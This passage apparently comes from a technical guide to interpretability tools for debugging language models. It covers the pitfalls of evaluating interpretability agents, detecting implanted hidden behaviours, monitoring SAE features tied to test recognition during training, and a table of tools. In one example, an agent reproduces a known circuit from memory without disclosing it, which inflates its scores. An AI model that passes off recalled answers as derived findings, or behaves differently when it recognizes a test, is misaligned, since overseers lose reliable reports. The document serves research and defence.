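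Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for an agent's failure to benefit from a tool that can provide useful evidence. The agent may never request the evidence, fail to distinguish it from noise, or fail to turn it into the right hypothesis. Developers should test the agent and tool together, because a tool that scores well on its own may not help the agent.

Hidden behaviours that researchers have trained into a model may also be unusually easy to detect. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an implanted behaviour often adds a concept that isn't in the prompt, which an agent can look for. The cause of a natural fault, however, is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name, which looks normal in a description. In their experiment, agents gained nothing from NLAs, SAEs or activation oracles on natural behaviours. Barez and colleagues also conclude that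 current tools give such agents no clear advantage, but they rely on the same experiment.

### Judging the agents themselves

An agent can produce a correct explanation without having learned it from its experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and let it use the logit lens, attention patterns and activation patching. It had to explain the parts of six circuits that researchers had already described. For each part, it proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its account, using about 14 tool calls on average.

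When GPT-5 compared the results with the published explanations, the agent appeared competitive with human experts. But Claude did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one pass. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the scores.

One of the six circuits was the one Redwood Research had found in GPT-2 small, which predicts the name in sentences like the milk prompt. Claude could list the circuit's attention heads and their roles from memory, without running an experiment. The problem was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper.

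The published explanations could also be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose points for disagreeing with the published explanation.

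To test whether Claude was using the evidence, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell sharply only when shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. Claude was therefore using the evidence to some extent, but its tolerance of so much noise could be due to memory or to patterns that survived the mixing.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, as an agent claims, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used this to score how well an agent had grouped the heads, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across five tasks, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, experts' groupings between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averages between −0.13 and 0.07. The check tests whether heads belong together, but not whether the description of their job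 is right.

Developers can adapt these ideas by planting a new fault in a test copy of their model, so the agent can't know the answer from its training. They can then run the agent with the tool, without it, and with shuffled tool outputs. If the shuffled outputs lead to the same report, the agent isn't using them. Having the agent record each step also helps. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents InterpAgent, which links every hypothesis about a feature to specific tests and their results, so a developer can repeat the tests instead of trusting the summary.

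### Use in practice

The clearest evidence of regular use comes from the companies that train the largest models. Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. For Opus 4.6, it also tracked SAE features on a sample of training transcripts. One group of features related to recognizing tests was active for genuine reasons in about 1 in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. This helped Anthropic find training tasks that looked artificial. The system card for Mythos Preview has a section on monitoring activations at scale during training.

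*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers compared a model before and after a harmful fine-tuning run. They first selected the SAE features whose activations had changed most. A developer can do the same with any fine-tuned open-weight model that has an SAE.

There is much less public evidence that developers use training data attribution for routine debugging. In one example, Ai2 used OLMoTrace to trace its own model's false knowledge cutoff. Large influence studies, including Anthropic's from 2023, have mostly been research projects. In the goblin case, OpenAI reported comparing rewards and searching for words, but didn't mention influence scores. Anthropic didn't mention them in its account of the translated prompts either.

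Laboratories may use attribution more often than they report, because a detailed report could reveal private training data. Most other developers can apply it only to their own fine-tuning data, which is often small enough to search directly.

Developers can also search for patterns they did not anticipate. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAE features to describe the documents in a dataset and look for unexpected correlations. In the fine-tuning data for Tulu 3, an open model, this method revealed that mathematics prompts in a special format led the model to write "I hope it is correct".

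### Choosing a tool

The costs below assume that the developer already has the model running and that someone has already trained any SAE, transcoder or NLA the tool needs.

| Question | Tool | Access needed | Cost | What a positive result supports | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What in the prompt triggers the fault? | Prompt edits | Text API | About 30 responses per edit | The fault depends on the part that changed | Make the same edit in other words |
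| What reason does the model give? | Self-explanation | Text API | One request | A hypothesis to test | Change the cited factor, then one it didn't cite |
| Which words influenced the answer? | Input attribution | Open weights | Seconds for gradient methods | These words are good candidates | Delete or replace them |
| Where did a head read from? | Attention pattern | Open weights | One run in eager mode | The head read from that token | Block the connection or ablate the head |
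| Which internal steps led to the answer? | Attribution graph | Open weights and transcoders | Gradient calculations for thousands of features | These features probably affected this answer | Turn a feature down in the original model |
| What does a feature stand for? | Automatic label | Open weights and an SAE | Free if a label exists; otherwise cents or less | The feature often fires on this kind of text | Write new examples, then steer and ablate |
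| Which concepts are present at a token? | Jacobian lens | Open weights | Two matrix multiplications | A concept is probably present | Swap the concept's direction for another |
| What else does the activation represent? | NLA | Open weights and an NLA | About 500 generated tokens per activation | A recurring theme is worth investigating | Check it with another method, then edit the prompt |
| Did the training data contain this wording? | Infini-gram | Training text | Seconds, without a GPU | The exact words were in the data | Count the matches and read their context |
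| Which documents contain this information? | BM25 or embedding search | Training text | Low for fine-tuning data | The model could have learned it there | Check that the documents state the key fact |
| Which examples taught the fault? | Influence scores | Weights and training data | From one gradient per example to several training runs | Removing these examples may reduce the fault | Removal test |
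| Did these examples cause the fault? | Removal test | Ability to retrain | About 20 short runs with an adapter | Removing them changes the fault rate | Repeat with the full training procedure |
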